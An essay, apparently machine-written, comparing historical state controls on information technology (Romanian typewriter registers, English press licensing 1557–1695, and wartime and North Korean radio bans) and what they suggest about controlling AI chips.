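# State controls on general-purpose information technology, from printing presses to AI chips

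## Where a state can intervene, and how to judge the result

Since at least the sixteenth century, governments have tried to control general-purpose information technologies, which are tools that make, copy, send or process information and have many ordinary uses. English monarchs limited who could run a printing press, and the Soviet Union kept photocopiers behind locked doors. The United States classed encryption software as a munition, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In each case, officials feared a few uses of a tool that most people wanted for other purposes.

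Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader who ruled from 1965 to 1989, required owners to register their typewriters with the police. PEN America's *Public Lives/Private Lives* includes an account of one town's registration day in 1985 by a writer who waited outside as a child. The state was rationing fuel and a presidential decree had banned driving private cars, so people brought their typewriters to police headquarters on foot through heavy snow, some using sleighs and others carrying them in pairs on stretchers. Each owner had to type a set text in person, which gave the police a sample of the machine's typeface. An owner who missed the session had an illegal typewriter and would probably lose it.

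By this account, owners had to come three times a year. A New York Review of Books report from the Ceaușescu years described a yearly inspection to check that nobody had tampered with the keys. Zsuzsa Diamantstein, in an interview for the oral-history archive Centropa, also remembered a yearly trip. Practice may have varied. The aim was attribution, which means tracing an output, such as a typed page, to the device or person that made it. If an anonymous leaflet turned up, the police could compare its letters with the samples on file.

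### One device, many uses

A typewriter can produce both leaflets against the government and shopping lists, and no mechanic can remove one ability and leave the other. A state that fears leaflets therefore has to regulate everyone who types, or wait until a leaflet appears and look for its author. Either course is more burdensome than banning something with a single purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports a common objection to the comparison, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. A ban on typewriters would likewise have disrupted every office, unlike a stricter ban on warheads, which few households would notice.

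Economists reserve the term "general-purpose technology" for technologies that change an entire economy, such as electricity or the factory system. The typewriter would hardly qualify. For a state trying to control a technology, however, the scale of the change matters less than how much the feared use overlaps with ordinary ones, and that overlap can be large even when a machine's effect on the economy is modest.

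With computers the overlap is nearly total, because a computer runs whatever program its owner gives it. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk to a hackers' congress, that no known general-purpose computer can run every program except the unwanted ones, as the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video* (2012) summarises it. To block one program, a maker has to add another that detects it and refuses to run it, and the owner, who has the machine in hand, may find a way to remove this lock. The argument is right about perfect prevention, but games consoles and phones that accept only approved software suggest that a lock can hold for most owners most of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the state wants to prevent.

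### Five control points

A control point is the stage at which a state intervenes. There are five, in roughly the order in which a device travels from the factory to its finished product:

- Manufacture: factories that make AI chips would have to register with the government and admit inspectors under Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends.
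- Import or export: during the Cold War the United States and its allies agreed, through a committee called CoCom, on goods that their firms could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc.
- Possession: Romanians who had a typewriter had to register it and explain to the police every year why they needed it, as the Associated Press recalled in *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).
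- Use: in September 1939 Germany made it a crime to listen to foreign broadcasts, and most listeners kept their sets.
- Output: for much of the seventeenth century an English printer needed an official's approval of each text before printing it.

At later control points, a state has to deal with more people but can aim its rules more exactly. A rule at the factory applies to only a few companies, but it affects every future buyer, harmless or not. A rule on output mainly burdens the people who produce forbidden material, but somebody has to read the output, and by the time the police find a leaflet, other people have read it too. States often combine control points for this reason. Romania kept typewriters out of the shops, registered the ones people already had, and forbade owners to rent them out or use them away from home, according to *Remember Typewriter Licenses?*, an essay from Pessimists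 Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over new technology.

Every control point also leads to its own kind of circumvention, in which people get the forbidden result by a route the control does not cover. Firms evading CoCom controls usually shipped their goods through third countries, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes enforcement as the committee's critical weakness.

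### Chokepoints and the installed base

A chokepoint is a stage of production or supply with so few firms or sites that whoever controls them controls the whole flow. A typewriter factory, for example, needs only a few inspectors. The installed base is all the devices users already have, and controlling it takes far more work. The child outside the Romanian police station heard hundreds of typewriters at once and had never imagined that the town held so many. If there were 300, three sessions a year would have produced 900 sample sheets for the police to collect, file and keep in order in that one town.

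But a chokepoint governs only the flow of new devices. Suppose a device lasts ten years and people replace theirs at a steady rate. A rule that starts at the factory today will cover a tenth of all devices after one year and half of them after five, and it will take longer if owners keep their old, unrestricted machines for more than ten years. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND study, describes this timing problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's risks are hard to see while its design is still easy to change, and by the time the risks are clear, change has become expensive. A large installed base adds to that expense.

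Software is even harder for a state to control, because anyone with a copy of a program can make another, so the number of copies in use can grow without a factory. Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found nonphysical assets far harder to govern than physical ones. In his reading, effective regimes have mostly monitored physical things.

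### Four questions for every case

A typewriter register and an export rule have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What did the rule require, and from whom?
2. What did the state need in order to enforce it?
3. How much of the feared activity did the rule stop, compared with what would have happened without it?
4. What did it cost lawful users?

Decrees and statutes largely settle what a rule required, although practice drifts from the text. Enforcement is harder to establish, because much of it happens outside the rule. The Romanian register needed a hall, some clerks and a filing system, but it also depended on an existing police state. The New York Review report describes a member of the secret police, the Securitate, with a permanent desk in virtually every business. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper, recounts that when the Securitate pursued the father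 of the poet Carmen Bugan, they interrogated the young Bugan and her grandmother and ransacked the house. A state without such a force would presumably get much less out of the same register.

Astral Codex Ten separates the direct harms of a ban from the indirect ones. A ban on cocaine directly deprives the people who enjoy it, and has indirectly brought no-knock raids and drug cartels. For information technology, the direct harm can be tedium. Diamantstein called the yearly typewriter check "a formal inspection", and said that her greatest joy in the revolution of 1989 was not having to carry the machine to the police any more. Indirect harms can reach much further. Vermeer finds some evidence that American export controls on encryption reduced American software firms' market share abroad. The controls also led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards,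 and researchers were still finding security holes connected with that practice in 2023, more than two decades after the government had dismantled most of the controls.

The burden of a control depends on what one counts. Astral Codex Ten points out that American rules on addictive medicines barely raise prices, with a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costing about $14. But the same rules are extremely burdensome if one counts the forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

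### Why the effect is hard to measure

Let B be the amount of feared activity that would have occurred without the rule, and A the amount that occurred under it. The effect of the rule is (B − A) / B, the share of the activity that it prevented. Neither number is on record. Police files cover only the part of A that the police found, and B cannot be observed because the rule was in force.

The number of leaflets police seize does not show what share a rule prevented. Suppose police in a town find 20 leaflets in a year, which is one in ten of the 200 produced. The rule stopped 80 per cent of leaflets if 1,000 would have appeared without it, but only 20 per cent if 250 would have. A rise in seizures would also be ambiguous, since it could mean more leaflets or better policing.

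A household could look compliant in the typewriter register while evading it. Carmen Bugan's parents had two typewriters, according to Gulf News' *Book review* of her memoir, *Burying the Typewriter*. They presented one for inspection and used it for things like shopping lists. At night they typed protest leaflets on the other, and they buried it in the garden before daylight. The second typewriter is publicly known because their daughter wrote a book about it, but evaders who were never caught and never wrote about what they did left no record.

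Fear leaves even less evidence, because a person who decides against typing a leaflet creates no page, no arrest and no file. The novelist György Dragomán, who grew up in Romania in the 1970s and 1980s, described how this worked to Sonja Pyykkö in *Evading power* (2014). There was no list of forbidden things, so people had to guess, and in one house search he lost a copy of the official magazine of the Hungarian communist youth movement. "The best censorship is self-censorship," he said. When people are guessing like this, nobody can work out how much of their silence is due to any one rule. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* reports that underground publishing never became as intense there as in other communist countries. It attributes this to Romania having the most repressive political police of them all, with the typewriter register as one of its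 instruments. But one would expect a weak underground press whether the register worked or was merely a nuisance in a country where people were already afraid.

Comparing neighbouring countries, or the same country before and after a rule, reduces the uncertainty a little, though countries with different typewriter rules tend to have different police forces as well. Occasionally there is a recorded forecast that can serve as a rough substitute for B. President Kennedy warned in the 1960s that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. The gap suggests that the controls had some effect, unless Kennedy was too pessimistic.

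A control can even lead to more of the feared activity than there would have been without it. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American limits on AI chips are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. That claim depends on what would have happened without the limits, so it is about as hard to prove as to refute.

### Tolerance for evasion

A control can be widely evaded and still serve its purpose. Its tolerance for evasion, meaning how much evasion can occur before it fails, depends heavily on that purpose. A government that fears a mass movement can put up with a hundred people typing banned texts at night if ten thousand others stay quiet. With nuclear weapons the tolerance is close to zero, because one bomb can destroy a city.

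Encryption falls somewhere in between, and whether the controls on it succeeded depends on what we think their goal was. In Vermeer's judgement, the American controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, yet motivated users still obtained it, and these may have been the people who worried the security agencies most. The controls partly succeeded if the agencies wanted most of the world's messages to stay readable, but failed if the aim was to keep strong codes from a few capable adversaries.

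The percentage of users a rule stops can be a misleading measure of its success, because the people who evade a rule are not a random sample of those it covers. A rule that stops 95 of every 100 would-be users may leave the five most determined, and so hardly reduce the danger. The problem is worse for information technology, because one evader with a machine can make copies for a great many readers.

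This history now comes up in arguments about AI because AI, too, has countless ordinary uses besides the feared ones. Pessimists Archive cites the Romanian typewriter licences as a warning in the debate over language models. Supporters of control, including Astral Codex Ten and Sastry and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, reply that advanced AI depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. They argue that so few firms produce the necessary chips that a state could act at that chokepoint and leave the owners of ordinary devices alone.

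## Licensing the printing press in England, 1557–1695

Printing worried rulers because it produced copies faster than officials could collect them. Robertson, in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, quotes an anonymous verse in which a printer turns out more in a day than one man could write in a year. William Caxton brought the press to England in 1476. From 1557 to 1695, with some gaps, English governments tried to control it by deciding who could print and what they could publish. For part of that time they also controlled the few craftsmen who made metal type, an early chokepoint.

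### A monopoly in return for searches

London's booksellers, bookbinders and manuscript illuminators formed a guild in 1403. In 1542 they asked Henry VIII for a royal charter but did not get one. His daughter Mary I, a Catholic who was trying to reverse England's break with Rome, granted it in 1557. As Deazley explains in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008), the charter forbade anyone in England to print for sale unless they belonged to the guild, now the Stationers' Company, or had a licence from the Crown. The Company had 97 members, according to UWM Libraries Special Collections' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*.

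Officers of the Stationers' Company could search premises and houses for books they suspected of sedition or heresy, according to the online archive Shakespeare Documented. The Company's own history also mentions a right to seize pirated works, meaning editions of a text that belonged to another member. The searches cost the Crown almost nothing because the searchers were tradesmen protecting their own income. But piracy hurt that income much more than heresy did, so they had less reason to look for heretical books.

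Historians disagree about whether Mary I meant the Stationers' Company to be a censor. Harry Ransom thought so, because she complained in the charter's preamble of "seditious and heretical books" and promised a remedy. John Feather and Cyndia Clegg see an ordinary trade grant, which the stationers had sought for themselves. Deazley leans towards their view, with good evidence. In June 1558, a year after granting the charter, Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books, some secretly printed in England. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, then confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. In 1559 she put church commissioners in charge of licensing, the approval of each text before printing. But only about 50 of the roughly 1,600 titles that the Company registered between 1557 and 1571 have a record of such approval.

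### Capping printers, presses and type

By the 1580s both the government and the richer stationers wanted tighter rules. Elizabeth faced a stream of attacks on her church from Catholics and from Puritans, the Protestants who thought she had not reformed it enough. Poorer printers, meanwhile, were revolting against the richer stationers. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), London had close to 200 printers in 1577, but no more than ten men controlled the most profitable books through royal monopolies. John Wolfe, who led the revolt, insisted that anyone could print any lawful book, and went to prison in 1582. A year later he admitted his "error", and the Stationers' Company took him in and gave him a share in the monopoly on the ABC and the catechism.

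In May 1586 the monopolists warned the Privy Council that heresy and treason would spread if everyone could print. Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, issued a decree that gave them much of what they wanted. Everyone with a press had to register it with the Company. Outside London, only Oxford and Cambridge could have presses. Presses less than six months old had to stay idle until the bishops thought the number of printers had fallen enough. Searchers could now destroy presses and type as well as confiscate books, and licensing passed to the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London.

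Licensing became more common. By Clegg's count, the share of entries in the Stationers' Register with an approval beside them rose from 3 per cent in the 1560s to 7 per cent in the 1570s and 42 per cent in the 1580s. But stationers registered fewer than 60 per cent of the books they printed in the 1580s, so perhaps a quarter of the decade's books had a licence on record.

The Star Chamber's decree of July 1637 went much further. The full text is in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, from Rushworth's seventeenth-century collection of state papers. The court allowed only twenty named master printers, besides the king's printers and those of the universities. Each of the twenty could keep two presses, or three if he had been a senior officer of the Company, so together they could have 40 to 60 presses. Each had to sign a £300 bond not to print unlicensed books. Anyone else who ran a press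 faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London.

The licenser received two handwritten copies of each new book and kept one so he could check whether anyone had altered the text after he approved it. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics, and the bishops and university heads licensed most other books. Printers had to put their own names and the author's on everything they produced, which let the state identify who was responsible for a book if the printer followed the rule.

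The court also named four type founders and allowed no others. Every press in the country needed type, and four workshops were easy to watch. A joiner and a smith could build a wooden press, and England had thousands of both. The decree only required them to tell the Company whom a press was for. Type was harder to make, because a founder needed a steel punch and a copper mould for every character, and then had to cast the letters one at a time. Printers had once made their own type, but founding seems to have become a separate trade some time before 1637. In 1597 the Company had made one founder sign a £40 bond not to supply type without telling its officers.

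Printers could get around the cap on type founders by using type they already owned or buying it from foreign founders, although the decree also required importers to notify the Company. The cap's effect is hard to judge because the decree was in force for only four years before Parliament abolished the court that issued it.

The limits on printers also gave some people a reason to evade them. According to the court, much "secret Printing in Corners" was done by journeymen, trained printers without their own shops, who could not find work. The court therefore required master printers to hire them, whether or not they needed the help. Joseph Loewenstein, quoted in Primary Sources on Copyright, found that everything new in the decree, with two exceptions, served the London stationers' monopolies.

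### Secret presses and books from abroad

An illegal press needed only a room and a few skilled people. In April 1588 officers of the Stationers' Company raided the shop of Robert Waldegrave, who printed Puritan books, and destroyed his press. By one account he carried off some of his type under his cloak. That October, in a country house at East Molesey near London, he printed a satire on the bishops written under the name Martin Marprelate. Sympathetic landowners then hid the press in one house after another in the Midlands. In August 1589 the Earl of Derby's men caught Waldegrave's successor, John Hodgkins, near Manchester with a new tract on the press. The last of the seven surviving Marprelate tracts still came out that autumn.

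The authorities did end the series, but they took about ten months to find the press, even though everyone in government wanted it found. The 1586 register helped little in the search because it listed only the presses whose owners had come forward.

Printing abroad was safer than printing in England. William Brewster, later a leader of the Plymouth colony in America, printed Puritan books in Leiden until the English ambassador persuaded the Dutch authorities to seize his type in 1619. England had no such influence over most Dutch printers, so the 1637 decree was meant to stop their books at the border. It banned the import of any book in English that had been printed overseas, even if the same text had appeared lawfully in England. All foreign books had to enter through the port of London, where nobody could open a bale until an officer of the Company and a clergyman or scholar chosen by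 the bishops were there to inspect it.

### The Licensing Act and Roger L'Estrange

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in the summer of 1641, as its quarrel with Charles I moved towards civil war, and for two years printers worked under very little control. In 1643 Parliament brought licensing back for its own purposes, and it kept the system despite the poet John Milton's attack on it the next year in *Areopagitica*. Milton argued that truth could prevail over falsehood in open debate, and that readers developed judgement by reading bad books as well as good ones. He also doubted that licensing could work, since anyone learned enough to judge every book would find the job unbearable.

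Charles II came to the throne in 1660. In May 1662, while a new licensing bill was before the Commons, he sent them a message that blamed the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" for much of the rebellion against his father, and asked them to hurry. The Licensing Act became law nine days later, and was in most respects the 1637 decree with Parliament's authority behind it. In the preamble, Parliament justified the cap on presses on the grounds that there were "no surer meanes" of preventing seditious books than reducing the number of presses. According to the text in British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, no new master printers could start until deaths had brought the total down to twenty, and there could be only four type founders. (Section 10 clearly includes the cap on founders, although Deazley's (2008) *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* lists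 it among the rules that Parliament dropped.) The penalties were milder than in 1637, with printers barred from the trade for three years for a first offence and permanently for a second.

The largest change was in enforcement, because royal messengers could now search alongside the Company. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, argued that printers and booksellers could not be trusted to police themselves, and that the Company's own members were undermining the rules. The government made him surveyor of the press that August. He licensed books outside the subjects reserved for other officials, oversaw the hunt for unlicensed ones, and quarrelled with the Company until he left the post in 1688. The government had concluded that the Company would put protecting its monopoly ahead of enforcement, and had started to pay for its own searchers.

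The Act needed regular renewal. Parliament let it lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685, and renewed it for the last time in 1693.

### Why Parliament let the law lapse

Early in 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing the Licensing Act again, but the House refused. The Lords put the Act back into the bill. On 17 April the Commons responded with eighteen reasons for leaving it out, which are in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired on 3 May.

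The first reason was that the law "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". It set no penalties of its own for seditious books, the Commons said, and left these to the ordinary courts, while it punished people heavily over matters that concerned neither church nor state. Most of the other reasons were about trade:

- The Company had a monopoly on most of the Latin and Greek classics, so scholars paid high prices for bad editions and could not import better ones.
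- An importer could be ruined while he waited for the bishops to send an inspector, and wet books could rot in the customs house.
- Customs officers were forbidden to open a packet of books without the inspectors, but could not know that it held books until they had opened it.
- A smith could be fined £5 for making ironwork for a press without notice, although he might not know what the iron was for.

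The Commons also had a few objections unrelated to trade. They opposed searches of private houses by day or night. They also pointed out that nobody had defined "offensive" books, so the word could have covered books against Catholicism under the Catholic James II, whom Parliament had replaced in 1689.

Much of this came from the philosopher John Locke, who had sent a memorandum to friends in Parliament a few months earlier. One of them, Edward Clarke, presented the Commons' reasons. Locke complained that a "lazy ignorant Company of Stationers" overcharged scholars while the unrestricted Dutch trade sold books for much less. He also argued on principle that people should be free to print whatever they could say, and answer for it afterwards if they broke the law. *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* (Robertson, 2020) quotes this argument at length. Locke thought gagging a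 man in case he talked sedition made no more sense than imprisoning everyone who might one day commit treason.

The historian Thomas Macaulay wrote in the nineteenth century that the Commons said nothing about whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse, and Deazley agrees that their reasons for not renewing the Act had little to do with freedom of the press. Robertson disagrees. He traces the influence of Charles Blount's 1693 adaptation of *Areopagitica*, and of a petition against licensing, through Locke's memorandum to the House. Friends of Locke also reported in March 1695 that supporters of the Act preferred to talk about literary property, because "licenser" was an unpopular word.

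Practical and principled objections both help explain the end of licensing, but the principled ones better explain why it never came back. The members who let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695 may have been thinking mainly of prices and customs. But when the Commons rejected a new press bill in 1699, one member present at the debate recorded the view that letting anyone decide what was fit to publish was contrary to the liberty of a free people. Most of the clergy still wanted licensing then, but they could not get it through Parliament.

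### Libel law and stamp duty

The government now had to wait for a text to appear and then prosecute. It relied mostly on the law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to publish attacks on the government, and on older laws against treason and blasphemy. John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old apprentice, was hanged for printing a pamphlet in support of the exiled Stuart line. Robertson reports that he was the last person executed in England for such an offence.

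Investigating became harder, though. Within weeks of the lapse, the government's law officers advised that it could no longer use general warrants to search houses for presses on suspicion, and would need sworn information about a particular place.

In 1712 Parliament imposed a stamp duty on newspapers and short pamphlets. Several papers folded before publishers found a loophole, which Parliament closed in 1725. The tax was a cruder control than licensing because it fell on loyal papers as well as hostile ones, but officials could collect it without reading them.

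### What the controls prevented, and what they cost

Counts of printed titles exist for the years around both collapses of control. *The end of censorship* (Clegg, 2009) gives the figures for 1641 and 1642, and Robertson gives those from 1670 onwards. The figures for the 1630s and 1640 are less reliable because they come second-hand from Far Outliers (2023), a blog that reproduces a passage of historical writing.

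| Period | Main control | Titles per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1630s | Star Chamber decrees | just over 600 | Far Outliers |
| 1640 | Star Chamber decrees | 848 | Far Outliers |
| 1641 | Star Chamber abolished in summer | 2,177 | Clegg |
| 1642 | very little | 4,188 | Clegg |
| 1670 | Licensing Act | 1,434 | Robertson |
| 1687 | Licensing Act | 1,457 | Robertson |
| 1691–94 (average) | Licensing Act | 1,749 | Robertson |
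| 1715 | libel law and stamp duty | 3,001 | Robertson |
| 1718 | libel law and stamp duty | 2,112 | Robertson |

The jump after 1640 is too large to be explained by differences in what survived. George Thomason, a London bookseller, was collecting pamphlets in these years and saved many that might otherwise have disappeared. But even without the titles in his collection, 1,456 remain for 1641, more than double the rate of the 1630s, and 2,054 for 1642, more than triple that rate.

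The cause of the rise in titles is less certain. The historian Fredrick Siebert believed that it happened because printers were free for the first time to print what they pleased. D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have challenged the importance of the end of licensing, and there are good reasons for doubt. With the country on the edge of civil war, people wanted news whatever the law. A count of titles also treats a single-sheet pamphlet the same as a thick volume of sermons, so the number could rise sharply while the presses used about the same amount of paper.

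The rise after 1695 was slower. If the 3,001 titles of 1715 show what printers would have produced in the early 1690s without the Act, then the Act prevented 42 per cent of titles. Using the 2,112 titles of 1718 instead gives only 17 per cent. Neither year is a good stand-in, because 1715 brought a rebellion and a flood of pamphlets, and by 1718 Parliament had made elections less frequent, which cooled political argument. Title counts also miss the growth of newspapers, because the catalogue counts each paper as one title regardless of how many issues it published. Most of the extra titles were presumably harmless, so even a perfect estimate would measure the Act's effect on printing in general, not on the sedition the government feared.

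The low rate of prosecution may understate the system's effect, because it leaves out books that nobody dared to print. Clegg estimates that between 1603 and 1625 fewer than 1 per cent of books were involved in any attempt to suppress them or punish their makers. A few unprinted books came to light later. William Denton published a defence of armed resistance to tyrants in 1689, after James II had fled, and explained that he had written it years before and hidden it because the government would not have stood for it. In the summer of 1695 William Trumbull, a secretary of state, complained that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts" now that the Act had expired, only months after the Commons had called it useless.

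The controls most likely restrained printers with a business to lose, and did much less against people willing to hide a press. That was probably enough for the government in quiet years, but not in a crisis, when a few determined printers could reach a large public. James II had the Act in force for most of his reign and still lost his throne in 1688. Matthew Tindal, who campaigned against licensing and so was not a neutral source, gave much of the credit for James's fall to tracts that "good men" had printed in secret.

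The controls burdened lawful users throughout the period. Opponents of the Act claimed in 1693 that licensing cost each printer or bookseller £20 to £40 a year, and that readers bore this cost through higher prices. Robertson cites estimates that around 1700, shortly after the Act lapsed, books in England were cheaper in real terms than at any time since printing began, although prices soon rose again. Under the controls, towns outside London had almost no printers. After 1695 anyone could set up a press in them, and printers soon opened shops in Birmingham, Chester and Salisbury.

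## Radio receivers, listening bans and jamming, 1933–1988

A government could not break up a foreign radio station the way English searchers could break up a secret press, because the transmitter stood in another country and customs officers could not stop its signal at the border. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, several governments instead confiscated people's radios, punished them for listening or jammed the broadcasts with noise. North Korea still does all three.

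### A radio in every home

Governments that feared foreign radio stations also needed radio for their own propaganda, so they wanted sets in people's homes, whereas no English licenser had wanted a press in every house. After the Nazis took power in 1933, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, backed a set called the People's Receiver. It was cheap enough for ordinary households, and its limited range kept out most foreign broadcasts, according to the introduction to *Decree by the Ministerial Council for the Defense of the Reich* (1939) in German History in Documents and Images.

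But German shops also sold better sets. In the year before the war Germans bought almost 3 million new radios, and Time's *Radio Battlefield* counted fewer than a million People's Receivers among them. Another 1.5 million were all-wave sets, which could pick up foreign short-wave stations. That brought the all-wave total to 6.5 million of the 12.58 million licensed radios, or about half.

The Soviet Union had wired radio, which was safer for the state. A relay station received the official programme and sent it by cable to loudspeakers that could not tune in to anything else. In the region around Nizhny Novgorod, the number of wired loudspeakers rose from just over 4,500 in October 1929 to nearly 44,000 two years later, according to The Chronicle of Current Events (2011), a blog that excerpts the historian Stephen Lovell's work on Soviet radio. Even then there was only one for every 35 families,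 and many people who wanted to listen at home bought an ordinary radio.

### Confiscation

On 25 June 1941, three days after Germany invaded, the Soviet government ordered everyone in the country to hand in their radios within five days. The text of the order is in *О сдаче населением радиоприемных и радиопередающих устройств* ("On the surrender of radio receivers and transmitters by the population"), a collection of wartime orders. Communications offices were to store the sets until the war ended. Clubs and workplaces could use a receiver for group listening at fixed hours. Anyone who kept a private set faced trial under wartime law.

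Some people in the army ignored the order. In August 1941 the deputy defence commissar, Ivan Peresypkin, complained that servicemen still had radios in their homes and offices, and told them to surrender these, including car radios. Six months later he complained again, saying that many commanders and political officers were using their rank to keep their sets and that some were listening to them.

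In the Gorky (now Nizhny Novgorod) region, the authorities collected more than 18,000 private radio sets in the second half of 1941. The number of sets that people kept is unknown. More than 7,000 new listening points opened in the same months, according to *World War II Radio in the Soviet Union*, an unsigned account from The World War II Multimedia Database. The Soviet state could therefore confiscate radios and still broadcast to its citizens, though with difficulty. Only 133 of the region's 174 government relay networks were working, and some overeager officials confiscated sets meant for group listening.

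In the Netherlands the German occupiers wanted to stop people hearing Radio Oranje, a Dutch programme that the BBC broadcast from London. They banned the sale of radios in December 1941, and on 13 May 1943 they ordered the Dutch to hand theirs in. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, a page on a website about Curt Bloch, a German Jewish writer who hid in the Netherlands, puts the number of Dutch sets at 1,200,000. The Germans got 840,000, or 70 per cent, and the Dutch hid the rest, which would be 360,000 sets, or about one for every 25 people.

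Both figures are unreliable. The number of hidden sets is probably just the difference between the two totals, which would also include broken and lost sets. The number of surrendered sets overstates obedience. *WW2 Clandestine Dutch Receivers* (2018) cites Anne Frank's diary from June 1943, which describes people all over the country looking for old sets to hand in so that they could keep another. Despite the ban on sales, employees of the electronics firm Philips and radio amateurs secretly built tiny receivers and hid them in cigar boxes and picture frames, according to Crypto Museum, although an owner risked a heavy fine or even death.

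Goebbels would not allow radios to be confiscated in Germany itself. Robert Wagner, the Nazi party chief of Baden, had ordered the seizure of up to a third of all radios in occupied Alsace. In February 1943 he proposed taking sets from Germans who did not actively support the state, and thought that one radio in ten would be enough to set an example. *Strafurteilen zum Trotz, sein Ohr dem Ausland geliehen*, Hensle's study of the listening ban in southern Baden, quotes Goebbels's diary, in which he rejected the idea as disastrous because it would deprive the regime of its best means of leading the people.

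### Fixed-tuned sets

German officials also considered restricting radios to approved stations or removing their short-wave parts, but gave up because of the technical work and the cost. More than 12 million sets were already in use.

Since 2006, North Korean law has required radios and televisions to have fixed tuning, so that they receive only state channels, and the state inspects and registers every radio. The penalty for a set that tunes freely is up to three months in a labour camp, according to 38 North's *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information* (2025). Ynetnews' *How 'Free North Korea Radio' smuggles truth across the border* reports that a harsher law in 2020 set a penalty of up to five years in prison for consuming unauthorised broadcasts. Defectors still describe modifying their radios or using smuggled ones.

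Estimates of how many North Koreans have a radio that can receive foreign stations vary widely. In 2010 the research firm InterMedia questioned 250 escapees and North Korean businesspeople in China, and 77 per cent had such a radio. In a 2022 survey of 100 people inside the country, about one in five did. The difference may not be due to better enforcement, because people who escape or do business abroad are likely to be more curious and better connected than their neighbours, and people still at home have good reason to deny owning an illegal radio.

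The biggest recent change came in 2025, when foreign broadcasting to North Korea fell from 415 hours a day to 89. The Trump administration's cuts took the American stations Voice of America and Radio Free Asia off the air, and in July four stations that South Korean intelligence is believed to have run also stopped broadcasting. Earlier that year a listener at 11 pm could try 25 frequencies, and on most nights the state's jammers left several of them clear. After the closures there were six, which 38 North judged few enough for the jammers to block completely.

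Enforcement continues. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; North Korea 2025* describes warrantless house-to-house searches for phones, storage devices and printed material. Amnesty International's *North Korea* (2026) adds that officials take bribes from people who fear punishment over foreign media, so the law falls hardest on those without money or connections. This is good evidence of how the system works but weaker evidence of current practice, because the last of the 25 escapees Amnesty interviewed in 2025 left in June 2020.

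### The German listening ban

Germany let people keep their radios but made it a crime to listen to foreign stations. Goebbels submitted his draft decree to the government on 1 September 1939, the day Germany attacked Poland. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, objected in the strongest terms the same day (Latour 1963, *Goebbels' „Außerordentliche Rundfunkmaßnahmen“*), but the decree became law.

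Anyone who deliberately listened to a foreign station faced penal servitude, or ordinary prison in lighter cases, and confiscation of the radio. Anyone who spread foreign news that might weaken German resistance faced penal servitude and, in especially serious cases, death. The ban covered stations in neutral Switzerland and even in Italy, Germany's ally. A court sentenced one woman to eight months although it believed she had only wanted to hear music.

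Listening left no trace, so the police needed informers. Hensle traces about half of the radio cases at the special court in Freiburg to denunciations, and suspects that the true share was higher. Informers often used politics as a pretext. A soldier trying to evict his tenants wrote to the Gestapo, the secret police, that the tenants were surely listening to Moscow, and suggested eavesdropping at the back window. The tenants were prosecuted and he got his house back. Another man reported his neighbours ten months after listening with them, and went to prison himself. Some listeners were easy to catch, such as a widow living above a bakery who clapped at the London news and played it loudly enough to be heard in the street.

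The Gestapo decided which cases went to court, and it sought prosecution for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the listeners it caught. It let the others go, or settled for a warning, the loss of the radio or a short detention. Party officials in Brandenburg gave a practical reason for leniency in 1941, when hundreds of people in every district were tuning in to find out why Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, had flown to Britain. They said that arresting them all would empty the workplaces.

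British estimates put the BBC's German audience at one to three million during the war, while German courts convicted a few thousand people of radio offences. If they convicted 5,000, that was between one in 200 and one in 600 of the BBC's listeners, and a smaller share if people who heard only other stations are included. The risk of a court case was small, but the punishment could be severe. Ordinary listeners in Freiburg were sentenced to less than a year on average, and people who passed on news to just over a year and a half of penal servitude. The Gestapo sent some to concentration camps after they had served their sentences, and at least two died after being sent to Dachau.

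According to Hensle, listening alone was not punishable by death, at least in the special courts, contrary to common belief. A justice ministry list for 1943 has 11 death sentences for radio offences out of 5,336 in all. The list undercounts political cases because the People's Court, which tried the regime's opponents, usually convicted them of treason or a similar crime instead.

The threat did not stop everyone from listening. In December 1939 Goebbels wrote in his diary that Germans were listening to foreign stations a great deal, and that he would have some draconian sentences passed and published. In 1941 the party made warning tags to fit behind the tuning knob, and its block wardens checked that people had attached them. A metalworker who confessed the following February said that his curiosity had still been greater than his fear. The SS intelligence service reported that people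 felt insulted by the tags, and its Munich office worried that they would give some owners the idea of listening.

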